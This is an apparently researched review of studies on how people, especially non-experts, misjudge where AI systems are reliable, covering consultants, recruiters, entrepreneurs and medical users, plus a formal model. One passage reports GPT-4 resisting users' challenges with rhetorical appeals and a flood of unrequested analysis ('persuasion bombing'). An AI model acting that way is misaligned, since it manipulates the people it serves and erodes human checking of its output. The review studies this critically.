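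People are more likely to revise their estimate of what a model can do after a wrong answer than after a right one. For 10,000 random pairs of questions, the average predicted chance of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. These figures don't measure the size of the revisions. In one pair, a right answer to a basic question about colors barely changes people's expectations for a complicated chemistry question, but a wrong answer does change them. One respondent explained a revision by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question."

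For most pairs of questions in the survey, seeing the AI's answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. This seems to conflict with other work, in which people form a single impression of an AI and apply it everywhere. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after they have seen evidence to the contrary. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which used controlled simulations, also found that expectations from one kind of task carry over to others. The results may differ because survey respondents saw only one answer from an unnamed model, and the next question was often unrelated, while a regular user of one chatbot has had time to form an opinion of it.

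People also seem to generalize better about other people than about AI. In a small side study, Vafa and colleagues showed respondents answers to chemistry and logic questions without saying which came from people and which from language models. When respondents became more confident that a person would get the next question right, that person was more likely to do so. This link was much less clear for language models. The human answers came from only 15 people, but the result is consistent with people using a rule they learned from one another.

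### Whether stronger models mislead people more

The most quoted claim in this work is that larger models can be worse when mistakes are serious. Vafa and colleagues tested this by comparing how well eight models' right and wrong answers matched what people would expect. Each model has a score between 0 and 1 at each of four thresholds for how sure a user must be before relying on it. Four of the models and three of the thresholds are enough to show the pattern.

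| | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B), a small model | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 is the best of the eight models at 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can make people overconfident and lead them to use these models where they shouldn't.

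The numbers support this only weakly. GPT-4 leads Alpaca by 0.103 at the 50% threshold, is still the best model at 90%, and trails Alpaca by 0.013 at 99%. The scores are estimated from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the table has no margins of error, so another sample might put the models in a different order at 99%.

The scoring method is a bigger problem. The model scores *b* on a question it answers correctly, where *b* is the user's belief that it would. It scores *α*(1 − *b*) on a question it answers wrongly, where *α* is how many times worse a wrong answer is than a missed right one. A threshold of 99% corresponds to *α* = 99. The researchers then divide the model's total by the highest possible total. At *α* = 99, nearly all of both totals comes from the questions the model got wrong, so the number of those questions almost cancels out and the score is close to the average doubt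 people had about them.

In an invented example with about the same gap as the one in the table, a strong model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and people are on average 63% confident that it will get those 20 right. A weak model gets 60 wrong, and people are 61% confident that it will get those right. If people are 65% confident about the questions that each model gets right, the strong model scores 0.38, slightly worse than the weak model's 0.39. Yet if people act on wrong answers in proportion to their confidence, the strong model does much less damage, because they act on about 13 of its wrong answers and 37 of the weak model's.

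The score also does not apply the threshold. Someone who needed to be 99% sure would not use a system they were 63% confident in, however accurate it was. The beliefs are also partly artificial, because BERT predicts whether a person would revise their estimate, and if so, a formula based on survey averages sets the new one. Each belief follows a single observed answer, while a regular user has seen hundreds.

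In the study, people were about as confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as in a much weaker model's. Non-experts who use a better model will get fewer wrong answers but won't be any better at suspecting them. It is unknown whether this holds for current models. The models tested date from 2023 and early 2024, no one seems to have published a repeat with newer ones, and people's expectations of AI have probably changed.

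### Judging an AI like a person taking a test

The survey shows that people's guesses have a structure but describes little of it. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) proposes that people judge an AI as they would a person, and assume that whatever is hard for people is hard for the AI. The paper calls this human projection.

Their model has two parts. First, people think of someone's results in a subject as depending on one overall ability and on the difficulty of each task. This works well for judging people, and designers of standardized tests use similar models. Second, when people judge an AI, they take a task's difficulty to be a weighted average, *λ* times the difficulty for humans plus (1 − *λ*) times the real difficulty for the AI. If *λ* is 0, people use the real difficulty for the AI, and if *λ* is 1, they judge the AI as if it were human.

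Under the model, easy failures and hard successes should influence people most. Suppose a student is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong student gets 98% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. Before any work is seen, the student has a 45% chance of getting a hard question right. By Bayes' rule, failing an easy question lowers this to 25%, because strong students almost never fail easy questions. Failing a different hard question lowers it only to 34%. Getting an easy question right raises it to 48%, and getting a different hard one right raises it to 59%.

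This reasoning goes wrong if the problems the AI fails aren't the ones people find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux gathered 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international mathematics test for schools, and measured the difficulty of each by the share of online participants who got it wrong. In August 2023, they also gave the problems to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including the easiest.

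Researchers asked 911 participants to predict how likely ChatGPT was to have answered each of ten problems correctly. Another 222 made the same predictions for a randomly chosen person. Participants solved each problem themselves before predicting, and the researchers never mentioned difficulty. On average, participants gave ChatGPT a chance of about 90% on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, but its real accuracy was close to 80% at every level of difficulty. Predictions for a random person fell from about 85% to 30%.

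The same participants therefore expected too much of ChatGPT on easy problems and too little on hard ones. This is hard to explain with theories that describe a person's misjudgment of AI with one number, such as the one in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which separates people who overestimate AI from people who underestimate it. The participants' predictions for ChatGPT were close to those of the most optimistic tenth of the group that predicted human performance, as if they imagined ChatGPT as a person who is very good at math.

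Participants predicted ChatGPT's result on a hard problem, saw whether it had solved another problem, and predicted again. After a success, their estimates rose more if the solved problem was hard, a difference that works out to about 13 percentage points between the experiment's easy and hard problems. After a failure, their estimates fell about 5 points further if the problem was easy. Some of the 13-point difference may come from similarity, since the solved hard problem was more like the one participants were predicting. The 5-point difference is the better measure of how much more people lower their expectations when ChatGPT fails an easy problem instead of a hard one, and it is modest.

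Projection can also affect what people use an AI for. In another experiment, 117 participants repeatedly gave math problems to either a person or an AI and saw the result each time. They then decided who should do ten easy problems and ten hard ones. The AI solved 66% of each kind, while people solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. The best choice is to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which yields 14.4 right answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI does everything and 10.1 if people do.

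In theory, someone who fully projects can never settle on the best choice, because they see the AI beat people on hard problems, conclude that it has more ability, and expect it to win on the easy ones too. Dreyfuss and Raux tried to weaken projection by changing how the AI looked. One group used "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them, and the other used a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% made the best choice, compared with 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Most people chose well even with Morgan, so they either projected only in part or had learned otherwise by the end. Giving the AI every problem was also a small mistake, losing 1.2 answers out of 20, whereas not using it at all would have lost 4.3.

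### Errors that look foolish

Outside a math test, people judge an error partly by whether a sensible person could have made it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot for parents on the website ParentData. Dewey finds the prepared question closest to the parent's and shows the answer prepared for it, which people have checked. When Dewey fails, it therefore typically gives good advice about something the parent didn't ask.

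The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges in which two users asked Dewey the same thing in different words. Other parents had rated the two replies in each pair as equally useless but found one misunderstanding much easier to excuse. For example, two users wanted to know which brand of car seat to buy. One got advice on where in the car to install the seat, and the other got a discussion of baby food brands.

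The experiment's 905 participants were parents of children under 18 or people who were expecting or trying for a baby. Each saw three good exchanges and then two bad ones. About half saw excusable errors in the bad exchanges, and the rest saw foolish ones. Both groups lost confidence in Dewey, but the foolish errors lowered people's estimate of its accuracy by 80% more and their trust in it by 75% more. Participants were then offered a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, and 39% chose Dewey after foolish errors, compared with 49% after excusable ones.

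The researchers also checked who used Dewey in the following three weeks. The rates were 1.3% and 3.3%, or about 6 people and 15, so this part of the result could easily have come out differently. Still, studies rarely have data on what participants did afterwards, and these participants were the kind of people Dewey is for.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the stronger reaction a mistake. They argue that a foolish reply is no more evidence against Dewey than an excusable one, because both were its closest match and users find the large majority of its answers very useful. That argument relies on how Dewey works, which the participants had no reason to know. The experiment also didn't test whether people who get foolish replies get worse answers to their other questions, for instance because Dewey handles their wording badly.

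A foolish reply from Dewey is safer than a subtly wrong one, whatever it indicates about the chatbot's quality. A parent who asks about car seats and gets advice about baby food will notice the mistake and not act on it. A reply on the right subject with a wrong detail could do real harm, and a parent who doesn't notice the error may trust the chatbot as much as before. In the interview study *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most participants said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. One judged by whether an answer was worded strangely. Non-experts who learn mainly from errors they can see will have a good idea of how often a system looks foolish but a poor idea of how often it is wrong. In the math experiments, by contrast, the researchers told participants whether each answer was right.

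People don't always lose more confidence in an AI when it fails at easy tasks, though. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected easy failures to reduce confidence more than hard ones, but found no clear sign of this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded, so a higher bid meant more confidence in the tool.

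More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But the average was 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The exception was people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, who bid significantly less after five errors on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated, but these participants are probably the most like the non-experts this report is about.

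The participants in this experiment saw ten attempts and a summary of the error rate, whereas those in the math experiment saw a single result. With ten results, they had less need to guess from how silly a failure looked. The failures also followed a pattern that was easier to spot than real failures usually do. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams could bid less on those and more on complex ones, so their average bid might not change.

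### When human difficulty is a good guide

Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error in itself. How a person would do is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows almost nothing about how an AI works. The alternative is to ignore difficulty and learn about each kind of task separately, which avoids the bias but takes longer, and people may give up on a useful system in the meantime. Which approach is better depends on how closely the AI's errors follow what people find difficult.

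In some areas, AI errors match people's expectations fairly well. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites research showing that people can often predict which images an AI will misclassify. Poor light, motion blur and distant or partly hidden objects cause trouble for both AI and people, although AI also makes some mistakes that nobody expects. The ChatGPT math results, where difficulty made no difference, come from one old model and one kind of question. Zhou and colleagues tested more models on a wider range of tasks and found that errors were more common on questions people expected to be hard.

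How hard people find a problem helps in deciding what to check first, but much less in deciding what to skip. When a person solves a hard problem, you can usually skip checking their easy ones, but Zhou and colleagues and Bhatia both found that AI models that solve hard problems still fail some easy ones. People are therefore most likely to misjudge an AI when they take success on a hard question as proof that it will get easy ones right, or failure on an easy question as proof that it will fail hard ones. Participants in the math study made both mistakes to some extent.

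Projection also requires knowing what is hard for people, and non-experts often don't. In the first version of the experiment with Morgan and the black box, participants didn't have to solve the problems, and many misjudged which group of problems was harder. The black box still made people less likely to give the AI everything, but it helped them find the best split only in the second version, after the researchers had labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school". Questions to a chatbot don't come with such labels. A tenant who asks whether a landlord can keep the deposit may not know whether a housing lawyer would find the question trivial or difficult.

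## Field experiments on relying on AI outside its range

A wrong guess about what an AI can do causes harm only when someone acts on it. To measure that harm, researchers have given realistic work to people with and without access to an AI and compared their results. The term "jagged frontier" comes from the best-known of these experiments, which studied consultants at the Boston Consulting Group.

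### The consultants' experiment

The 758 consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* took part in May and June 2023. They first did a task without AI, so the researchers could measure how well each of them worked alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups. The first continued without AI. The second could use GPT-4, in the version available at the end of April 2023, through a platform much like ChatGPT. The third had the same access and a prompting overview, which consisted of videos and documents on using GPT-4 effectively.

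The consultants had incentives to try. Those who made an honest effort earned recognition that counted toward their annual bonus, except for the bottom 5% of performers. The firm also told supervisors about the top 20%.

Each consultant did one of two kinds of work. In the first, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for an imaginary footwear company. They had 90 minutes to answer 18 questions, which included thinking of ten shoes for a neglected market or sport, dividing the market into segments and writing copy for a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 gave useful answers to such questions from simple prompts. Business students then scored every answer from 1 to 10.

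The other 373 consultants advised the head of an imaginary clothing company on which of its three brands (men's, women's or children's) to invest in to increase revenue. They received a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders, and had up to an hour to write a memo of 500 to 750 words. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interview notes changed the conclusion. GPT-4 got the answer wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews.

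| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe questions (inside the frontier)** | | | |
| Average score, 1 to 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Share of questions answered | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case (outside the frontier)** | | | |
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the note, 1 to 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

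On the shoe questions, the consultants with AI did better on every measure. The two AI groups combined completed 12.2% more questions than the group without AI, reached the last one 25.1% sooner and scored about 32% higher. According to BCG, around 90% of participants improved. The AI groups' lead in scores was smaller, between 12% and 14%, when design students rated only the creativity of the shoe ideas, one idea at a time, and larger, between 36% and 39%, when three of those students graded all 18 questions.

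Weaker consultants seemed to gain the most. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports an improvement of 31% for those who scored in the bottom half on the first task and 11% for those in the top half. But these gains are measured against each person's own earlier score, and someone who had a bad first round will usually do better in the second anyway, so part of the difference is probably chance.

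The result reversed on the brand case. About 65% of consultants with AI recommended the right brand, compared with 84.5% of those without it. The paper's abstract describes those with AI as "19% less likely" to be right, but 19 is the difference in percentage points, and the relative drop is about 23%. The error rate more than doubled, from 15.5% to about 35%.

Most consultants with AI still got the case right, even though GPT-4 gave the wrong answer when used in the obvious way. They must have guided it to the right answer, overruled it or relied on their own reading. If GPT-4 helped nobody who would have failed alone, then among consultants who would have been right without it, it misled about 16% in the group without the overview and about 29% in the group with it.

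Readers could not tell from the writing that a note's recommendation was wrong. Graders who didn't know the right answer scored each note for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, and the AI groups scored higher whether their recommendation was right or wrong. By the paper's estimates, a wrong note written with AI scored around 7, and a right note written without it scored around 6. A chief executive who read both notes but not the interviews would probably have preferred the wrong one. That executive is a non-expert in the sense used here, and relies on AI without using it directly.

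### What the prompting overview did

Consultants who received the overview did about 11 percentage points worse on the brand case than those who had only GPT-4. Writers often cite this as evidence that training people to use AI makes them trust it too much.

The evidence that the overview had an effect is weak. A gap at least this large would appear 8% to 10% of the time even if the overview had no effect, depending on which characteristics of the consultants the analysis accounts for. That meets the 10% threshold for significance but not the 5% threshold most researchers use. The evidence for a difference between either AI group and the group without AI is much stronger.

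There is firmer evidence that the overview group worked faster. It spent about 26 minutes on the case, compared with 31 for the group with GPT-4 alone, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The consultants could finish early, and nobody rewarded them for speed, so the overview may have made them readier to accept what GPT-4 gave them. It may also have taught them to get a finished-looking note with less work. The results don't distinguish between these explanations. The overview slightly raised scores on the shoe questions, where the AI was good, compared with GPT-4 alone. A later section covers a different kind of training, which shows people where an AI fails.

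### How far the result carries

The 19-point loss comes from a single task that the researchers designed to produce it. They started from the business cases BCG uses in job interviews and revised the task over several rounds of pretesting until GPT-4 reliably failed. Mollick recalls in One Useful Thing's *Centaurs and Cyborgs on the Jagged Frontier* that this was hard to do. They also pretested the shoe questions to make sure GPT-4 did well on them. The experiment shows that a consultant's ordinary work contains tasks of both kinds. It can't show how common each kind is, because the researchers chose the ratio of 18 tasks where AI helps to one where it hurts.

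The two tasks also differed in that the brand case had a right answer and the shoe questions didn't. If graders had scored only the coherence of the brand notes, AI would have appeared to help there too. A shoe memo with a false claim about the market could have earned a good score from a grader who didn't check it. Some of the contrast between inside and outside the frontier may exist because mistakes could be detected in only one of the two tasks.

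The researchers registered their design and main analyses in advance, but the registration didn't include the idea of a jagged frontier or a detailed description of the tasks, so they hadn't publicly predicted that AI would help with one task and hurt with the other. The experiment also didn't measure which tasks the consultants expected GPT-4 to be good at, so the conclusion that they couldn't see the frontier is based on how they performed when they were free to ignore the AI.

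The participants were early in their careers but highly selected, since BCG accepts only about 1% of applicants. Most of them could solve the brand case without AI, so bad advice could lower their accuracy a lot. Someone with no business training might have picked the right brand a third of the time by guessing, and bad advice could have taken away at most those lucky guesses. But they would also have been less likely to notice that the interviews contradicted the spreadsheet.

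Nobody seems to have published a test of later models on the brand case. They would very likely do better, since the case requires combining a table with a few pages of text, and models have improved greatly at that since the spring of 2023. If a current model solves the case, it can no longer be used to study how people respond when the AI is wrong. The finding about how the consultants behaved in that situation might still hold, but testing it again would require a new task that current models fail.

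### When the consultants pushed back

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, by Steven Randazzo, Hila Lifshitz and others, examined what happened when consultants challenged AI answers to guard against errors. Stackpole's *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (2026) reports that the study covered 244 BCG consultants. The same number had GPT-4 for the brand case, so these are almost certainly the same people.

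When users questioned the AI's analysis, it typically argued harder instead of reconsidering, appealing to its credibility, to logic and to the user's emotions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that it also flooded users with data and analyses they hadn't asked for, which could overwhelm them into setting aside their own judgment. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Many companies rely on a "human in the loop", an employee who checks the AI's work before anyone uses it. Lifshitz argues in an MIT Sloan article that a system that pushes back this way compromises that safeguard.

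Non-experts depend on challenging an AI even more than consultants do, because asking "are you sure?" requires no knowledge of the subject. The reply is useful only if the AI is more likely to stand by a right answer than a wrong one. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 answers right and defends 90% of its answers when challenged, whether right or wrong. It then defends 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so a defended answer still has an 80% chance of being right, and the user has learned nothing. If it defended only 30% of its wrong answers but still 90% of its right ones, it would defend 6 wrong answers and 72 right ones, and the chance would rise to 92%. Challenging the AI would also be uninformative if it always gave way or never did.

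It is unclear how much damage the arguing did. Every consultant who had AI used the same GPT-4, so there was no comparison group whose AI argued less. Some consultants may have recommended the right brand despite these arguments. Companies have also retrained their models many times since 2023, and current ones may respond quite differently when challenged.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

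People who rely on an AI too much might rely on it still more if it improves. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, the lead researcher on the consultants' experiment, had already studied this possibility in recruiters. His paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* starts with a simple mathematical model of a recruiter deciding whether to interview a candidate.

The candidate is either good enough or not, and is good enough with probability *p*. The AI sends a signal *s* between 0 and 1, where a high number suggests a good candidate. A number *a* describes how precise the AI is. At *a* = 1 the signal is pure noise, and as *a* grows the signal approaches certainty. After seeing the signal, the recruiter should believe that the candidate is good with probability

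*p s*ᵃ⁻¹ / (*p s*ᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)ᵃ⁻¹)

The recruiter can then act on this belief or study the application closely. Close study always reveals the truth but takes effort *C*, on a scale where a correct decision is worth 1. It is worthwhile only when the belief lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. With *C* = 0.1, for example, the recruiter looks closely unless the AI's signal has left them at least 90% sure either way.

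A more precise AI reduces errors by making each signal more trustworthy, but it also increases them because the recruiter is sure more often and checks less. If *C* is 0.1 and half of the candidates are good, the model gives these results.

| Accuracy of the AI alone | Decisions the recruiter makes without checking | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 85% | 51% | 1.6% |
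| 97% | 90% | 0.7% |

In this example, the 85% system leads to more mistakes than either the weaker or the stronger one. The recruiter isn't being careless, because the effort they save makes them better off with the 85% system than with the 75% one, while the employer bears the extra errors. In the model, close study always finds the truth, which makes attention more valuable than it usually is.

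To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters from a freelancing website. Each judged 44 job applications only on the candidate's mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' skills, so he knew the right answers. The recruiters got either no AI or a system that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The systems were prediction programs, not chatbots. He told the recruiters how accurate their AI was and let them practice with it on eight applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted.

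Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application than those with the 85% system, were less likely to simply follow the recommendation, and judged the candidates more accurately. Dell'Acqua found that this pattern came from the more experienced recruiters.

The difference in accuracy was small. In a critical blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from the study's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker system and 74.4% with the better one. The weaker AI's advantage was clearer on a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, but it was barely statistically significant. In *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick describes recruiters with the better AI as making worse decisions than those with no AI, but by Collins's figures they were about two percentage points more accurate.

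Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy caused the difference. The instructions described one AI as performing "very well" and the other as performing "well", among other differences in wording, and he suspects that people don't react differently to 75% and 85% accuracy. He expects the difference in participants' accuracy to disappear if someone repeats the experiment, though he is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort.

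In this experiment, relying on the AI too little lost more accuracy than relying on it too much. The better AI was right 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have overruled about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones in every hundred. Recruiters with the weaker AI were about as accurate as that AI alone. Even professionals find it hard to infer mathematical ability from a résumé, so recruiters who stayed alert could add little. Non-experts are usually in the same position, and paying more attention doesn't help them much unless they know what to look for.

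### Entrepreneurs in Kenya

The consultants and recruiters worked on assigned tasks, but in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) let people choose what to ask the AI. They used Facebook advertisements to recruit 640 small business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included fast-food joints, poultry farms and internet cafés. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had run the business for a year.

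Half of the owners received a business adviser on WhatsApp that ran on GPT-4. The researchers had given it information about small Kenyan businesses so that it would suggest, for example, borrowing from a savings group instead of raising venture capital. It answered most questions with three to five pieces of practical advice. The other half received business guides written for entrepreneurs in developing economies, but almost nobody used them. The researchers surveyed the owners about revenue and profit four times over the next two months.

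On average, the adviser made no detectable difference. But the researchers had planned in advance to analyze businesses performing above and below the median before the experiment separately. In the journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the AI made the weaker businesses do nearly 10% worse and may have made the stronger ones do over 15% better. The loss is more certain than the gain. In the 2024 version, the range of plausible effects was entirely negative for the weaker businesses but just included zero for the stronger ones.

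Otis and colleagues then looked for where the two groups diverged. Owners who used the adviser sent it 4,810 messages, and the weaker and stronger groups asked about the same subjects about equally often. The researchers trained a program to tell the groups apart by their questions, but it did no better than chance. It also failed when they trained it on the AI's answers. The weaker owners therefore don't seem to have picked worse tasks for the AI or received worse advice.

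Owners of weaker and stronger businesses acted on different advice. Owners with the AI adviser received about 24 suggestions on average. Among weaker businesses, 39% of owners without the AI mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes, and the share was about 12 percentage points higher among those with it. Owners of stronger businesses were more likely to describe changes that fit their own circumstances, such as finding another source of power for blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

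Cutting prices can be sensible advice, but it depends on the business. Suppose a shopkeeper buys an item for 80 shillings, sells it for 100 and sells 50 a week, for a profit of 1,000 shillings. If she cuts the price to 90, she has to sell 100 a week to earn the same. Whether she can depends on her customers and competitors, and the adviser had no information about them beyond what she had typed. Its suggestions could be sensible overall and still include one that would lose her money. This failure differs from the brand case, where GPT-4 gave everyone the same wrong answer.

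David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise "as a complement to AI access". The study is consistent with that view, but its analysis of what the owners asked and did was exploratory and relied on their own descriptions of their businesses. Weaker owners could also have had less money, so a cheap generic change might have been all they could afford. A program could not tell the questions apart, but similarly worded questions can still differ in quality.

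This is the opposite of the result on the shoe questions, where the weaker consultants gained the most. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to how much choice each group had. The consultants had a fixed list of questions on which GPT-4's suggestions were mostly good, so using them was rarely a mistake. The entrepreneurs had to sort good suggestions from bad ones, which takes much the same skill as running the business well. Most everyday use of chatbots looks more like the entrepreneurs' situation than the consultants'.

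### The public with medical questions

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to studying ordinary people who can't check the answer. The Oxford team gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom short medical scenarios and asked what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do about it, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right answers. Participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the comparison group, whatever they would normally use at home.

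The models alone, given the full text of the scenarios, named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than the comparison group.

Some of the loss occurred because participants often left out important symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations. The rest occurred because the models usually offered several possibilities, and participants who had seen the right one often didn't include it in their answer. Neither problem has much to do with the models' medical knowledge. A doctor would ask about the missing symptoms and say which possibility was the most worrying, and these models often did neither.

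When given the full scenario, however, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time on average, so their own errors were a large part of the problem here. People using the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, again no better than the comparison group.

The participants were imagining someone else's illness from a written description. A person in pain might describe it more fully and take the answer more seriously. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. A higher score on medical exams wouldn't by itself fix the problem, though, because these models already almost always named the condition correctly when given all the facts.

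Users have a harder time than researchers telling where AI is reliable, because reliability can depend on which details a question includes. An AI may give a reliable answer to "what could this headache be?" if the user mentions that it came on suddenly and that their neck is stiff, but not if they leave those details out. To know which details matter, users would already need some of the knowledge they are asking for.

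### How typical these losses are

Researchers choose situations that interest them, so a few striking experiments are a poor guide to how often AI makes people's work worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large improvement. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

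The recruiters fit this pattern well. They did slightly better with AI than without it, but those given the better system did much worse than that system did by itself. The brand case is unusual because people did worse with AI than without it. Experienced programmers in a 2025 trial also took longer with AI than without it, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI on their own, adding the AI usually improved their results.

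These findings are easier to reconcile given that most of the 106 experiments used many questions, while the brand case is a single question that the AI gets wrong. In an invented example, people answer 70 of 100 questions correctly alone, and the AI answers 80 correctly. When people see the AI's answers, they get 85% of the 80 questions it gets right and 50% of the 20 it gets wrong, for a total of 78 correct answers (68 plus 10). That is better than they did alone but worse than the AI, as in the average experiment. On the 20 questions the AI gets wrong, though, their accuracy drops from 70% to 50%, about the same loss as in the brand case.

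The average also depends on the kind of work. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the losses came mainly from decision tasks, while results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image. The consultants' two tasks fit this pattern. Only a small share of the 106 experiments involved creating anything, and nearly all 106 predate the wide use of chatbots. Many tested programs that classified images or predicted outcomes, and participants usually saw the AI's answer to a question the researchers had already asked it. The Oxford participants had to ask the questions themselves, and they didn't get even the usual gain over people working alone.

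## A formal model of using a system whose reliability is hidden

The Kenyan entrepreneurs and the people with medical questions had to decide whether to follow an AI's advice without knowing how good that particular advice was. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, models this decision mathematically in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He starts from simple assumptions about where a system errs and works out when the system is worth using, how much a user gains by knowing where it fails, and how fast they can find out. He doesn't fit the model to any real system.

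### Tasks on a line

In the model, every task is a point on a line, and its right answer is a single number, such as a price or a dose. The right answer varies randomly along the line, much as a share price does over time (a process called Brownian motion), so nearby tasks have similar answers. The system knows the exact answer at some scattered points. For a task in between, it draws a straight line between the nearest known answers on either side and uses the value at that task, which is the best guess possible from what it knows.

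The true answer will usually have wandered away from that straight line. Suppose the two known points are a distance *X* apart and the task lies a distance *d* from the left one. The error variance σ², which is the average squared size of the error, is then

σ² = *d*(*X* − *d*) / *X*

The error variance is zero at a known point and rises to *X*/4 in the middle of the gap. Its average over the whole gap is *X*/6, which is 1/3 for a gap of length 2 and 4/3 for a gap of length 8.

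Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Short spans between pylons are stiff, and long ones sag. Suppose the bridge alternates between 2-meter and 8-meter spans. The average span is 5 meters. But long spans make up 8 of every 10 meters, so a person walking across spends 80% of the time on them, and the span under their feet averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Someone who can accept an average of up to 6 meters underfoot should stay off this bridge, but would wrongly think it safe if they relied on the 5-meter average.

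Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. It also explains why the average passenger's bus is fuller than the average bus. In Gans's main model, the known points are scattered at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The average gap is then 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ. Dividing this by 6 gives the mean error variance a user faces, 1/(3λ), which is twice the value calculated from the average gap.

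Gans argues that many benchmarks repeat the engineer's mistake by giving each field the same weight, however much of people's work it covers. In the model, if an employer adopts a system that only just passes such a test, the system's average error in use will be twice what the employer can accept.

### Using the system blind

A task is worth giving to the AI if the error there is small enough for the purpose. Gans sets the value of doing without the AI at 0 and the value of a perfect AI answer at 1. The value of using it on a task is then

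1 − σ²/*q*

where *q* is the error variance at which the AI becomes no better than doing without. It equals the extra value of a right answer, compared with what the user would otherwise have, divided by the harm that each unit of error variance does. It is small for a drug dose and large for a list of party games.

A blind user knows only the system's average quality, so they must use it for everything or for nothing. On average they can expect

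1 − 1/(3λ*q*) = 1 − 1/*R*, where *R* = 3λ*q*

A user should adopt the system only if the average error they will meet is no greater than the error they can tolerate. This means that *R*, the tolerable error divided by the average error, must be at least 1. A better system (higher λ) or lower stakes (higher *q*) raises *R*.

### Knowing where it works

A calibrated user knows σ² for the task at hand. They give a task to the AI only if σ² is at most *q*, so on average they never lose by using it. They also gain something at any value of *R*, because some tasks always lie close to a known point. The paper's formulas give these average values per task, counting the tasks that the calibrated user keeps away from the AI as 0:

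| *R* | Blind user who uses the AI for everything | Calibrated user | Share of tasks the calibrated user gives to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −3.00 | +0.09 | 18% |
| 0.75 | −0.33 | +0.26 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | +0.34 | 62% |
| 2 | +0.50 | +0.55 | 88% |

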